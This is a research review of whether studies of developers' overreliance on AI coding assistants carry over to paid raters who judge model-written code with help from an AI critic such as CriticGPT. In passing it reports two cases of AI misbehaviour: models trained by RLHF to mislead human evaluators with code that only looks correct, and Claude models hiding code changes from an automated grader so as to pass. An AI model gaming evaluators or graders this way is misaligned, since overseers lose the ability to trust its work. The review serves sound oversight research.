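# Whether findings on developers' overreliance on AI apply to raters who judge model-written code with an AI critic

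## What are the two settings, and what counts as overreliance in each?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better without it. Researchers have studied it at length among software developers, who use AI assistants to write and review code. In the other setting, AI laboratories pay raters to judge their models' output, including code, and use the judgments to train or evaluate those models. Sometimes the rater gets help from a critic, a second model that reads the task and the answer and comments on what is wrong with the answer. Few studies have examined raters who use critics, so it matters whether the findings on developers also apply to them.

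### One task in both settings

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a small programming task from an earlier study of developers by Perry and colleagues. The task was to write a Python function that receives a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4 wrote a tidy function that converts the path to its full form, opens the file if the resulting text starts with "/safedir", and otherwise raises an error. The check is unsafe because a path such as "/safedir-private/keys.txt" also starts with those characters but is in another directory, and a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside "/safedir" can lead anywhere on the disk.

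A developer who needs this function asks an assistant for it and reads the answer. The developer might test one path inside "/safedir" and one in an unrelated directory, and get the expected result both times. The developer then pastes the code, including the flaw, into the project.

A rater sees the same task and the same answer, but only has to score the function, not use it. The rater also sees comments on the code from CriticGPT, a critic that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI. One comment identifies the unsafe check and suggests a safer one. Two others are that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated these two issues. A rater who accepts every comment will be right about the security flaw but may score the answer lower than it deserves.

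Critics also make plainer mistakes. At least one of CriticGPT's comments on a related task, encrypting and decrypting a string, described a flaw that did not exist. Such a comment is a false alarm, also called a "hallucinated bug" in the literature on critics. A nitpick is a true comment about something too minor to matter. A miss is a real flaw that the critic or the person does not report.

### Why laboratories want help for raters

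Laboratories use raters' scores in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human ratings of a model's outputs and train a separate reward model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. They use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate everything the original model produces during training.

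*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether a program is correct, whether a rater with limited time considers it correct, and what score it gets from the reward model, which stands in for the rater. Training optimises only the score. If raters regularly overlook some kind of flaw, the reward model learns to score programs with that flaw highly, and training then favours programs that look correct over those that are.

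In their experiment with code, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the share that were correct barely rose. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the students wrote.

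Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, to imitate how the students checked programs. These tests agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The result is therefore strong evidence about training on lenient checks, but somewhat less direct evidence about training on human ratings. When the team rewarded full correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

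A critic is meant to make human checking stricter. McAleese and colleagues assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the resulting data will train a better model, but warned that critics may introduce new biases and that consistent biases in the ratings may damage training. A developer's overreliance on an assistant harms one project, whereas many raters who trust the same critic too much make the same mistakes, which training can carry into the model.

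By 2026, automatic checks do part of this work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI for a living, describes software engineering as the exception among professions because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should, whereas in other fields companies pay professionals to write grading criteria. Anthropic (2026) reports that an automated system graded its Claude models' code in some training exercises, and that the models sometimes hid changes to the code from that system to pass. Anthropic also uses Claude models to grade answers in some evaluations.

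AI companies still use human raters, but it is hard to tell how many of them judge code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but does not state how much of this work involves code. The job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) listed 350 open coding and software evaluation roles on December 5, 2026, at a median advertised rate of $60 an hour. The board can earn commissions on sign-ups, and at least one of its listings was nine months old, so the count shows that a market for such work exists but is weak evidence of its size.

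### How to tell overreliance from agreement

Definitions of overreliance vary in strictness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person first decides correctly, then changes the decision after receiving wrong advice. The stricter definition is more useful here because a rater who would have overlooked a flaw anyway does no worse by following a critic that also overlooked it.

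Agreement with an AI is therefore weak evidence that a person relied on it. A rater and a critic who both call the "/safedir" check unsafe agree because both are right, and they may also miss the same flaw independently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes how often people agree with an AI from how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing, and treats only cases of initial disagreement as clear evidence on reliance. Switching is not overreliance if the AI was right. To establish overreliance, an experimenter needs to know the right answer and what people would have decided unaided. For code, the right answer can come from thorough tests, an expert's review, or a flaw the experimenter inserted deliberately.

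The unaided judgment can come from the same person. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered a question, saw a language model's advice and answered again. For the cases where the advice was wrong, the measure of good judgment is

self-reliance = (times the person rightly kept their own answer) / (times the person rightly kept it + times the person wrongly took the advice).

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, in a survey of earlier research, that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces overreliance. A two-stage experiment, which asks for that initial decision, may therefore show less overreliance than a workplace where people see the AI's output first. Developers using an assistant normally see its output first, as do raters whose screen already shows the critique.

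Another way to measure overreliance is to compare assisted answers with answers that people gave to the same items without help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items with known answers, most of them unrelated to programming, and combined three raters' answers on each item by vote. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. On items that the model got wrong when tested by itself, the raters were wrong 63.3% of the time without help and 79.4% with it. The assisted error rate alone would overstate the model's effect, because raters got most of these items wrong even without help. The difference is 16.1 points, and Shi and colleagues caution that the help may not have caused all of it, because the comparison is observational.

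Their overall figures would have hidden the problem. Accuracy across all items slipped only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the raters did 7.3 points better with help wherever the model was right. The model was right on 65.3% of items, and the two shifts nearly cancel:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 percentage points.

An experiment that reports only whether people with AI outperform people without it cannot show how much they overrely.

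### Two ways to trust a critic too much

A developer deals with one AI, and trusting it means accepting code. A rater deals with two, the model that wrote the answer and the critic that comments on it. Critics write about faults, so trusting one usually means rejecting the code or marking it down. (When the rater has to choose between two answers, a comment against one of them also helps the other.) For a rater who always defers to the critic and simply accepts or rejects each answer, the possibilities are these:

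| The code | The critic | The deferring rater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Reports nothing | Accepts it | Correct |
| Sound | Reports a flaw | Rejects it | The critic's false alarm becomes the rater's |
| Flawed | Reports the flaw | Rejects it | Correct |
| Flawed | Reports nothing | Accepts it | The critic's miss becomes the rater's |

Overreliance on a critic can mean accepting its false alarms or assuming that code is sound because the critic flagged nothing. Research on alarms and automated equipment has long distinguished the two. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. "Overreliance" in the ordinary sense covers too much of either. Psychologists call it an error of commission when people follow wrong advice, and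 an error of omission when they overlook a problem the aid did not flag.

The distinction matters in practice because different experiences reduce each kind of trust. According to Drnec and colleagues, people who see many false alarms spend time verifying alarms and comply less, whereas people who see many misses watch the system more closely and rely on it less. A critic that produces many nitpicks and false alarms could therefore lead raters to doubt its comments but still trust it when it flags nothing.

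A critic can also comment on some lines and not others, as CriticGPT did when it made several comments on the "/safedir" function. A rater who sees a list of faults may assume it is complete and stop looking, so a critique full of true comments can still lead the rater to miss a fault.

Work outside programming shows that people do act on false alarms. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching for cancers with a computer that marked suspicious areas reported more cancers that were not there when a mark was wrong than when there was no mark. However, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that in most studies of alarm systems, people instead trust their own judgment too much and perform worse with the alarm than the alarm would have performed alone.

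A rater can rely too much on an AI critic by trusting its silence about flawed code or by accepting a false alarm. Trusting silence is closer to the developer's mistake, since in both cases a person accepts flawed code. A rater also accepts flawed code when they ignore a correct comment because the code looks convincing, which combines too little trust in the critic with too much in the model that wrote the code. A rater who accepts a false alarm rejects sound code, and a developer who only pastes in an assistant's function can't make the equivalent error.

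### What it would mean for a finding to transfer

Safety researchers already borrow from studies of other users, though how far they can do so depends on what they expect to carry over to raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, treats the design of help for raters as a problem in human-computer interaction, which already has a large body of research. It warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also calls for closer engagement with human-computer interaction research.

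If some developers accept an assistant's output without checking it, we can at least expect some raters to accept a critic's comments without checking them, or to assume the code is correct when the critic flags no problems.

A stronger expectation is that whatever makes developers follow wrong output more often also makes raters do so. If a tight deadline has this effect on developers, it should have it on raters too. The two groups have to be compared on how often they follow wrong output, not on how often they accept code, because a hurried developer who defers to an assistant accepts more flawed code, while a hurried rater who defers to a critic prone to false alarms rejects more sound code.

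The most demanding expectation is that the size of an effect carries over, so that a figure measured on developers predicts the figure for raters. That would require people of similar skill, working with AI systems that are wrong about as often and as convincingly. Such figures are sensitive to how often the AI is wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the model was wrong on 34.7% of items, and its help lowered raters' overall accuracy by 0.8 points. If the model had been wrong on only 10% of items, and its help had shifted accuracy by the same amounts on the items it got right and on those it got wrong, overall accuracy would have risen by about 5 points.

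## What have studies of developers using AI assistants found?

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), the most cited study on this subject and the source of the "/safedir" task, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The results were first released in 2022 and the assistant ran on an early OpenAI code model, so the error rates are out of date. Experiments with newer assistants have found little or no harm to security, but many of the developers still submitted flawed code and thought it was fine.

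### The 2022 experiment

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people and kept the results of 47, after the rest failed a screening question or quit. Two thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% wrote code professionally. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to a group with an AI assistant and 14 to a group without one. Each person received a $30 gift card for a session of up to two hours, whatever the quality of their code. Both groups could search the web and run their programs. The assistant, built on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, had its own panel, where people typed prompts and copied any answer they wanted.

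The participants knew the problems concerned security. The researchers dropped one of the six problems because its wording was too vague. Two raters graded the solutions to the other five for correctness and, separately, for security. In the "/safedir" task, a solution was correct if it opened files inside the directory. It was secure if it blocked both symbolic links and paths containing "..", which leads to the parent directory. The table gives the share of each group whose solution was fully correct and the share whose solution had no security mistakes.

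| Task | Correct, with assistant | Correct, without | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 67% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 55% | 64% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside "/safedir" (Python) | 45% | 36% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 52% | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 15% | 21% | 21% | 14% |

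People with the assistant wrote fewer secure solutions to the first four tasks and slightly more to the fifth. The gap was clearest for encryption, where about half of the assisted solutions were outright insecure, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. Assisted participants were also more likely to use trivial ciphers, such as swapping each letter for another. For signing, insecure solutions usually used a library with an unsafe source of random numbers. The assistant's code often relied on libraries labeled insecure in their own documentation.

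The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The unaided group had only 14 people, so each person counts for about seven percentage points. Once Perry and colleagues controlled for security classes, student status and years of programming, the assistant's effect across all tasks fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). No single task's result passed the stricter threshold they set to allow for running several tests.

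The paper's figures for the database task are also inconsistent. The risk in this task is SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input. The paper's text reports this vulnerability in 36% of assisted solutions and 7% of unaided ones, a statistically significant difference. Its results table gives 21% for unaided solutions, and that smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

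The screen recordings also support this result. Two of the researchers watched all of them and traced each security mistake to the assistant, the internet, the participant or some combination. For every type of mistake, the assistant contributed to at least as many cases as the participant did, and often to most of them.

Participants also rated how secure they thought their solutions were, and the assisted group's average rating was higher on every task. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without, but the second figure means little because it comes from only two people. Within the assisted group, people whose code was flawed generally trusted the assistant more. On the "/safedir" task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant's security at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions.

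### A smaller effect in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in the same period, reported in *Lost at C*, and found almost no harm. They asked 58 students to complete eleven functions in a C program that stores a shopping list as a chain of records, each pointing to the next. The students had two weeks and received $50. Half of them got suggestions as they typed from code-cushman-001, another early OpenAI model. Three of the researchers then read the code together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked its security flaws.

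Sandoval and colleagues report that students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate "no greater than 10% more" than students without one. The 10% is a tolerance they chose in advance, not an increase they measured. They tested whether the assisted group's rate of these bugs per line of code could be more than 10% higher. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). On average, the assisted group had fewer of these bugs per line, by up to 22%.

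Which group looks better depends on the measure. Students with an AI assistant wrote more code than those without one (about 281 lines each against 248) and completed more functions, but they had slightly more severe bugs per compiled function (2.21 against 2.09). The difference is small either way, whereas Perry and colleagues found large gaps when they assessed whether a whole solution was secure.

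The tasks probably explain more of the contrast. Perry's first four tasks each depend on one or two decisions, such as which cipher or library to use, and the assistant's choices were often poor. C code that handles memory leaves room for many small errors, and the unaided students also made plenty of them. Perry's own C task also showed no clear harm to security. Model strength is an unlikely explanation, because Sandoval's assistant used the weaker model. Time may also have mattered, since two weeks allow more testing than two hours.

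### Experiments with newer assistants

Codex-davinci-002 was built to complete text rather than hold a conversation. People who asked it for C often received JavaScript or Go, and about half of them adjusted its "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the output is. Developers now rarely get code in the wrong language or have to adjust the temperature.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment with a newer assistant. They paid 44 freelance developers 100 Australian dollars each to write two Java programs in two hours, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. They told the developers that the programs would be judged on both correctness and security. Everyone completed the easier task, opening an encrypted connection to a server, in an average of 14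 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to connect a program to a Gmail account through OAuth, a system that lets users grant access without sharing a password. Copilot raised the share of working programs from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a version. Nobody in either group checked that the certificate matched the server's name. Copilot made no significant difference to any type of flaw.

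*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 159 developers each received $60 to build the login and link pages of a small website in Python. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Among the sites that worked, those built with AI had slightly higher average security scores (2.07 out of five with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, compared with 1.81 without AI), but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

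Gemini seemed to help with some flaws and not others. Among unaided developers, 40% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% of those using free Gemini and 20% of those using the paid version. SQL injection vulnerabilities were also less common with Gemini, the reverse of what Perry and colleagues found. More than 90% of the sites in every group were open to forged requests. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but people with a background in security did not write more secure code than those without one.

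These experiments suggest that the 2022 result does not apply to AI assistants in general. According to Jost and colleagues, Asare and colleagues had found before these experiments that 25 students and professionals wrote more secure C code with Copilot on complex problems and did no worse on simple ones.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily developers could extend code written with AI, rather than how secure it was. Developers added a feature to a Java program with or without AI, and other developers then extended the result without AI. Most of the 151 participants were professionals. The second group worked about as fast, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. The experiment took place in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents, which plan, run and revise code, came into wide use. GPT-4o is from the same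 year, so even the recent papers provide little evidence about how developers treat the work of such agents.

### Four findings that often run together

The evidence differs considerably across four common claims about developers who use AI: that they accept flawed code, become overconfident, check less and understand less.

Researchers have observed developers accepting flawed code. One of Perry's participants received signing code that lacked an import statement, added the statement, wrote tests and submitted the code when they passed, although it was still insecure. In Sandoval's experiment, the researchers logged every suggestion and traced the origins of 564 security flaws in the assisted students' code. The students had written 63% of the flaws themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted. More than half of the accepted flaws remained in code that the students later edited.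 The students wrote 60% of the code by hand, so the suggestions were about as prone to flaws as their own work.

Researchers can partly observe overconfidence by comparing what developers believe about their code with what expert graders find in it. Mousavi and colleagues asked developers after each task whether they had solved it securely. All 44 programs written with Copilot and all 44 written without it were insecure, but developers disagreed that their solution was secure for only three of the assisted programs and eight of the unassisted ones. The difference was not significant, so most of the overconfidence was present without Copilot. Perry's finding that an assistant increases overconfidence has not clearly held up with a newer assistant.

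The claim that developers check less rests largely on inference and on what they say about themselves. Perry and colleagues suggested that assisted participants may have searched the web less, which would explain why fewer of them learned how to resolve a path safely, but they did not report measuring this. Surveys mostly suggest the opposite, though people may well overstate how careful they are. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 89.8% of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh said they regularly verify AI-generated code. The 27 professionals interviewed for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) said they distrust AI suggestions and check them much as they check code from people.

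Behavioural evidence also gives the claim little support. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people, most of them recruited from university classes, to label what they were doing in recordings of their own screens. Those who worked with AI put more of their effort into evaluating and verifying code than those who worked without it. However, the groups were not random. People who rarely used AI were put in the group without it, and they may have worked differently anyway. People also naturally spend more time verifying when they have generated code to verify.

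What developers check for may matter more than how much they check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task. The researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and a review by someone else in 2%. Their confidence in their evaluation was not reliably linked to the checks they described. A developer who runs the code can easily miss a flaw like the one in the "/safedir" function.

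For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of those in the coding sessions asked for security in their first prompt, even when they had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security more when they review code and less when they write it. If so, developers reviewing code under time pressure have to catch security flaws that they used to prevent while writing it.

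The best evidence that AI use weakens understanding is a randomised trial of 52 software developers by Shen and Tamkin (2026), as described in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Participants who used AI during a learning task scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they did not finish the task significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. The trial measured what participants learned, not whether they accepted wrong code, so it is evidence of a separate problem. Professionals surveyed by Jahan and colleagues also worried about growing dependent on AI and understanding their code less. Borg's result does not contradict this, because the people who extended the code in that study had not written it.

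### How much of this is overreliance?

Much of the flawed code in these studies is not evidence of overreliance, because the developers would probably have done no better alone. All the developers in Mousavi's study left out the check on the server's name, with or without Copilot, so Copilot's omission of it did not make their code worse. Sandoval and colleagues also had the model write entire programs alone and audited five of them. These had 2.02 severe bugs per function that compiled, slightly fewer than the unaided students' 2.09. In that setting, a student who accepted every suggestion would have written code about as secure as that of a student who accepted none.

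Perry's study provides the strongest evidence of overreliance. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so the unaided group's results give an estimate of how the assisted group would have done alone. On the "/safedir" task, 73% of the assisted solutions were insecure, against 50% of the unaided ones. Perhaps half of the assisted group would have written insecure code anyway, and the assistant added about 23 percentage points. On the encryption task, it added about 37. These are net figures, so if the assistant also prevented some people's mistakes, it caused more mistakes than the figures show. The unaided group was small, so chance could also account for part of the gap.

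Even that extra harm has more than one cause. Lack of skill can explain why both groups made mistakes, and it probably also made some people worse at spotting the assistant's mistakes. On two of the five tasks, participants without security experience copied far more of the assistant's output than those with it, 22% against 9% for encryption and 25% against 7% for the database. There was little difference for signing and "/safedir". One of Jost's participants, who used the free version of Gemini, admitted they didn't know enough about security to tell whether its code was insecure. Someone in that position may have little choice but to trust the assistant.

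Another cause is that developers rarely ask for secure code. Only 1% of the prompts in Perry's study mentioned security or safety. In Mousavi's, only two developers deliberately raised security, although all of them knew that it counted. When the researchers later reopened 38 saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practice, it corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified encryption versions and 42% of the missing server-name checks. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that developers using AI tools to write password-storage code put convenience before security unless their instructions explicitly required it.

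Some of the flaws in the developers' code thus came from what they failed to ask for. A rater who receives a finished critique doesn't run this risk, because the rater writes no prompt. The same follow-up requests also show that a review can be incomplete, and this limit does apply to critics. For the OAuth programs, Copilot gave advice on storing secrets but never mentioned three other kinds of flaw that all of them contained, so anyone who took its review as complete would have missed those. One developer made the opposite mistake during the experiment itself and left the code unchanged after asking Copilot for a security review and receiving sound advice.

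The cleanest way to separate the effect of trust from those of prompting and skill is to give developers an assistant designed to give bad advice. Oh and colleagues (2023) did this with 30 professional developers in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, and those with a poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. In Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, 76 freelancers wrote code to store passwords, most of them with a version of ChatGPT altered to give insecure advice. According to Bappy and colleagues, the freelancers often accepted suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords, without checking them properly. Security reminders and written guidelines made this less common.

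These two experiments are good evidence that developers follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence of how often it makes them do worse, because 40% of Jost's unaided developers stored passwords insecurely. The studies by Perry, Sandoval, Mousavi, Jost and their colleagues all compared different people or different tasks, so they can estimate overreliance across a group but cannot identify which developers would have got the task right on their own.

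## What happened when paid raters judged model code with a critic?

There is much less evidence on raters with critics than on developers with assistants, and most of it comes from OpenAI. The first experiment used summaries of texts rather than code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked contractors paid by the hour to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, each with a button that copied it into the rater's own list. Raters with this help found about 50% more flaws, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. Some summaries contained a deliberately hidden flaw, which raters found 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Saunders and colleagues worried that raters might be accepting invalid critiques, so they had the writers of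 these misleading summaries check the lists. The writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not. Because raters with help listed more critiques, the number judged invalid rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Raters with help also scored the model's summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. These summaries had no independent score, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Saunders and colleagues had earlier asked raters to compare answers, which is closer to what RLHF requires, and used the combined judgment of five unaided people as the right answer. Critiques written by people made single raters significantly more accurate, but those written by the model brought only small gains that could have been due to chance. The team dropped the comparison task because detecting any effect took too much labeling.

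### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code. They first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once, although the team did not strictly enforce this.

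Contractors often disagreed about which critique of unaltered code was better, because they could not be sure what was wrong with the code. Having contractors insert bugs solved this problem, because they then knew at least one thing that a good critique had to mention. Critics that the team trained only on unaltered code did much worse in its automated tests.

The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a false alarm, how concise it was and how good it was overall. Contractors usually rated their own descriptions higher than other people did.

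The team then trained the critic through RLHF, with a reward model that predicted the overall scores. CriticGPT is meant to correct for raters' mistakes, but its own training is also vulnerable to them. If contractors mistook some convincing false alarms for real bugs, training would have made the critic more likely to write them. The inserted bug only partly guards against this, because it helps a contractor recognise one true comment but not refute the others.

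The last step takes place when the critic is used. A search program forces the critic to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, samples four versions of the critique and keeps the two with the highest predicted scores. It then makes the critic add another comment to each of those two, again in four versions, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That gives 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidate critiques, from which the program picks the one with the highest value of

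predicted score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues could therefore adjust this balance without retraining the critic. In most experiments, they used a setting that produced four comments on average. They did not know which balance would be best for raters, and said that finding out would require collecting data and training separately for each setting.

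Before the search step, CriticGPT had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs it was trained on. If a rater assumes code is sound when the critic reports no problems, these omissions are worse than random misses, because the rater will repeatedly approve the same types of flaw.

### What raters did with the critic's comments

To test the critic, McAleese and colleagues had raters write critiques with and without it. The raters came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about fifty minutes per critique, five times as long as Wen's students had for each program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline tasks, but declined only 4% of them. When raters worked with the critic, its comments were already in the form they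 started from. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add new ones.

This form makes acceptance the default, because a rater who did nothing submitted CriticGPT's comments unchanged. In the experiment on summaries, a rater had to click a button to adopt a critique, so doing nothing meant submitting an empty list. The raters working with CriticGPT often kept its comments unchanged, but they also often deleted them. They edited or added comments less often.

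Other raters from the same pool then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The main results are for natural bugs, which came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault.

| | Unassisted rater | Rater with CriticGPT | CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often raters preferred it to an unassisted rater's critique | – | 60.4% | 62.8% |
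| Completeness | Lowest | Higher | About the same as the rater with CriticGPT |
| False alarms and nitpicks | Fewest | In between | Most |

In OpenAI's public summary of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the main result is that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure measures how often a second rater preferred an assisted critique to an unassisted one, with ties counted as half, rather than how accurate the critiques were. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, so their preferences are a fairly noisy guide to quality. They disagreed less when they had a description of a known bug, as they did in this test.

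The paper's margins of error also look narrower than usual because they are 69% confidence intervals. The interval for assisted raters runs from 58.0% to 62.8%. A conventional 95% interval would be almost twice as wide but would still be above 50%. It would also include the critic's own 62.8%, so there is no sign that adding a rater to the critic produced critiques that people liked better. Adding a rater did lower the rate of false alarms and nitpicks.

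The critics did even better on inserted bugs. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the shortness of the human reviews, then to raters' unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe than the natural ones. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, so the results on natural bugs are a better guide to ordinary rating work. But those results somewhat overstate how well people do, since a person had already caught every natural bug.

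### How much of this was overreliance?

The clearest sign of overreliance in the experiment is that raters who used the critic produced more false alarms and nitpicks than raters who worked without it. Their final critiques included some of the critic's comments that they would never have thought of themselves. OpenAI lists as a limitation that raters (it calls them "trainers") sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs, but it doesn't say how often.

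The true rate of false alarms may be higher than the measured one, because the raters who decided which comments were false alarms came from the same pool and had the same gaps in their knowledge of Python libraries. A false comment that convinced one rater to keep it may also have convinced the rater who checked it.

However, the raters did not defer to every comment. Their critiques were about as complete as the critic's own but contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks. Deleting comments at random would have made the critiques less complete, so the raters were able to tell many of the bad comments from the good ones. The search program could also reduce spurious claims by shortening critiques, but at a similar level of completeness, raters working with CriticGPT made fewer such claims than the critic did at any setting.

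McAleese and colleagues do not report how often raters kept false comments or deleted true ones, so how well the raters judged the critic's comments is unknown. Suppose a critic writes 100 comments, 70 true and 30 false. One group of raters deletes 20 of the false comments and keeps the rest. Another deletes 20 false and 20 true comments, then adds 20 true ones of its own. Both groups end up with 70 true comments and 10 false ones, although the first trusted the critic and filtered its output, while the second wrongly distrusted it on 20 comments and made up for that by searching the code itself. Totals for completeness and false alarms therefore cannot distinguish between the two groups, but the real raters rarely added comments, which suggests that they were closer to the first.

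The same rarity matters for the other kind of overreliance, which is assuming that the critic has found every bug. Assisted raters were no more complete than the critic alone, so they seem to have found little that it had missed. There may have been little left to find, or the raters may have seen a list of four plausible faults, checked those and stopped looking. One could test this by comparing how often raters found the bugs that the critic missed, with and without its critique. If they found fewer with the critique, its omissions misled them. McAleese and colleagues do not report that comparison either. Since assisted raters were more complete overall than unassisted ones, any loss of this kind was smaller than the gain from the critic's true comments.

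All the code in the test contained a known bug, so the test also could not show the most damaging effect of a false alarm, which is that a rater rejects sound code. And the raters wrote critiques, whereas a laboratory mostly needs scores. A false comment left in a critique does no harm to training if the rater still scores the code correctly.

### Choosing the correct program

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment in which raters' verdicts could be checked against test results. They used difficult competition-style programming problems, which come with tests that determine whether a solution is correct. For each problem, they sampled ChatGPT's solutions until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Raters saw both solutions, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct. They could not run the code.

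The critiques made no significant difference to raters' accuracy, which fell as the problems became harder, with or without critiques. The critic often could not find the bug in the failing program. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it was at a disadvantage because the team had to draw many samples to find a pair of solutions that people could not easily tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

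This result does not contradict the one on natural bugs, because the two settings were so different. The problems were harder, the time limit was less than half of what raters usually took, and raters could not run the code, which was their best way to check a comment. The critic was also an early version without the search step, so the result is weak evidence about how the final version of CriticGPT would have affected the same raters.

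It is better evidence of the limits on how much a critique can help. The critic reviewed both programs, including the correct one. If it called both faulty, the rater learned nothing about which to choose. If it described an imaginary bug in the correct program and missed the real one in the other, a rater who trusted it chose wrongly. The average does not show how often this happened, just as overall accuracy hid the harm in the study by Shi and colleagues. The raters may also have largely ignored the critiques.

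### The answers that raters had called "flawless"

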